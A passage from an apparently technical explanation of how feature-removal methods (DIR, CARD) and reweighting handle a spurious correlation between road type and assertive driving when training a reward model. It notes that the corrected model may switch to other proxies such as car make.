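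Methods that remove information about a named feature could also remove information about assertiveness in the two-road example, where 90 percent of highway clips and 10 percent of residential clips show assertive driving. When a pair has one assertive and one gentle clip from different roads, the assertive clip is from the highway in 81 of 82 cases. If DIR removed all information about which clip came from the highway, little information about which driver was assertive could remain in these pairs. CARD's definition would exclude assertiveness altogether, since it isn't independent of the road. Both methods would work better on a log in which assertive driving was about equally common on each road, but they would be much less necessary there.

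Reweighting may transfer more easily. It requires a benchmark in which road type predicts the wrong answer, such as one that pairs gentle highway clips with assertive residential ones. Labelers could build a small one by hand. The training log must also contain such clips, so reweighting still depends on overlap.

In driving, too, a reward model that can no longer detect the road may rely on the make of car instead. To find out whether it does, engineers would have to train a policy on the corrected reward and compare its speed, following distance, braking and choice of route with those of a policy trained on the original reward.
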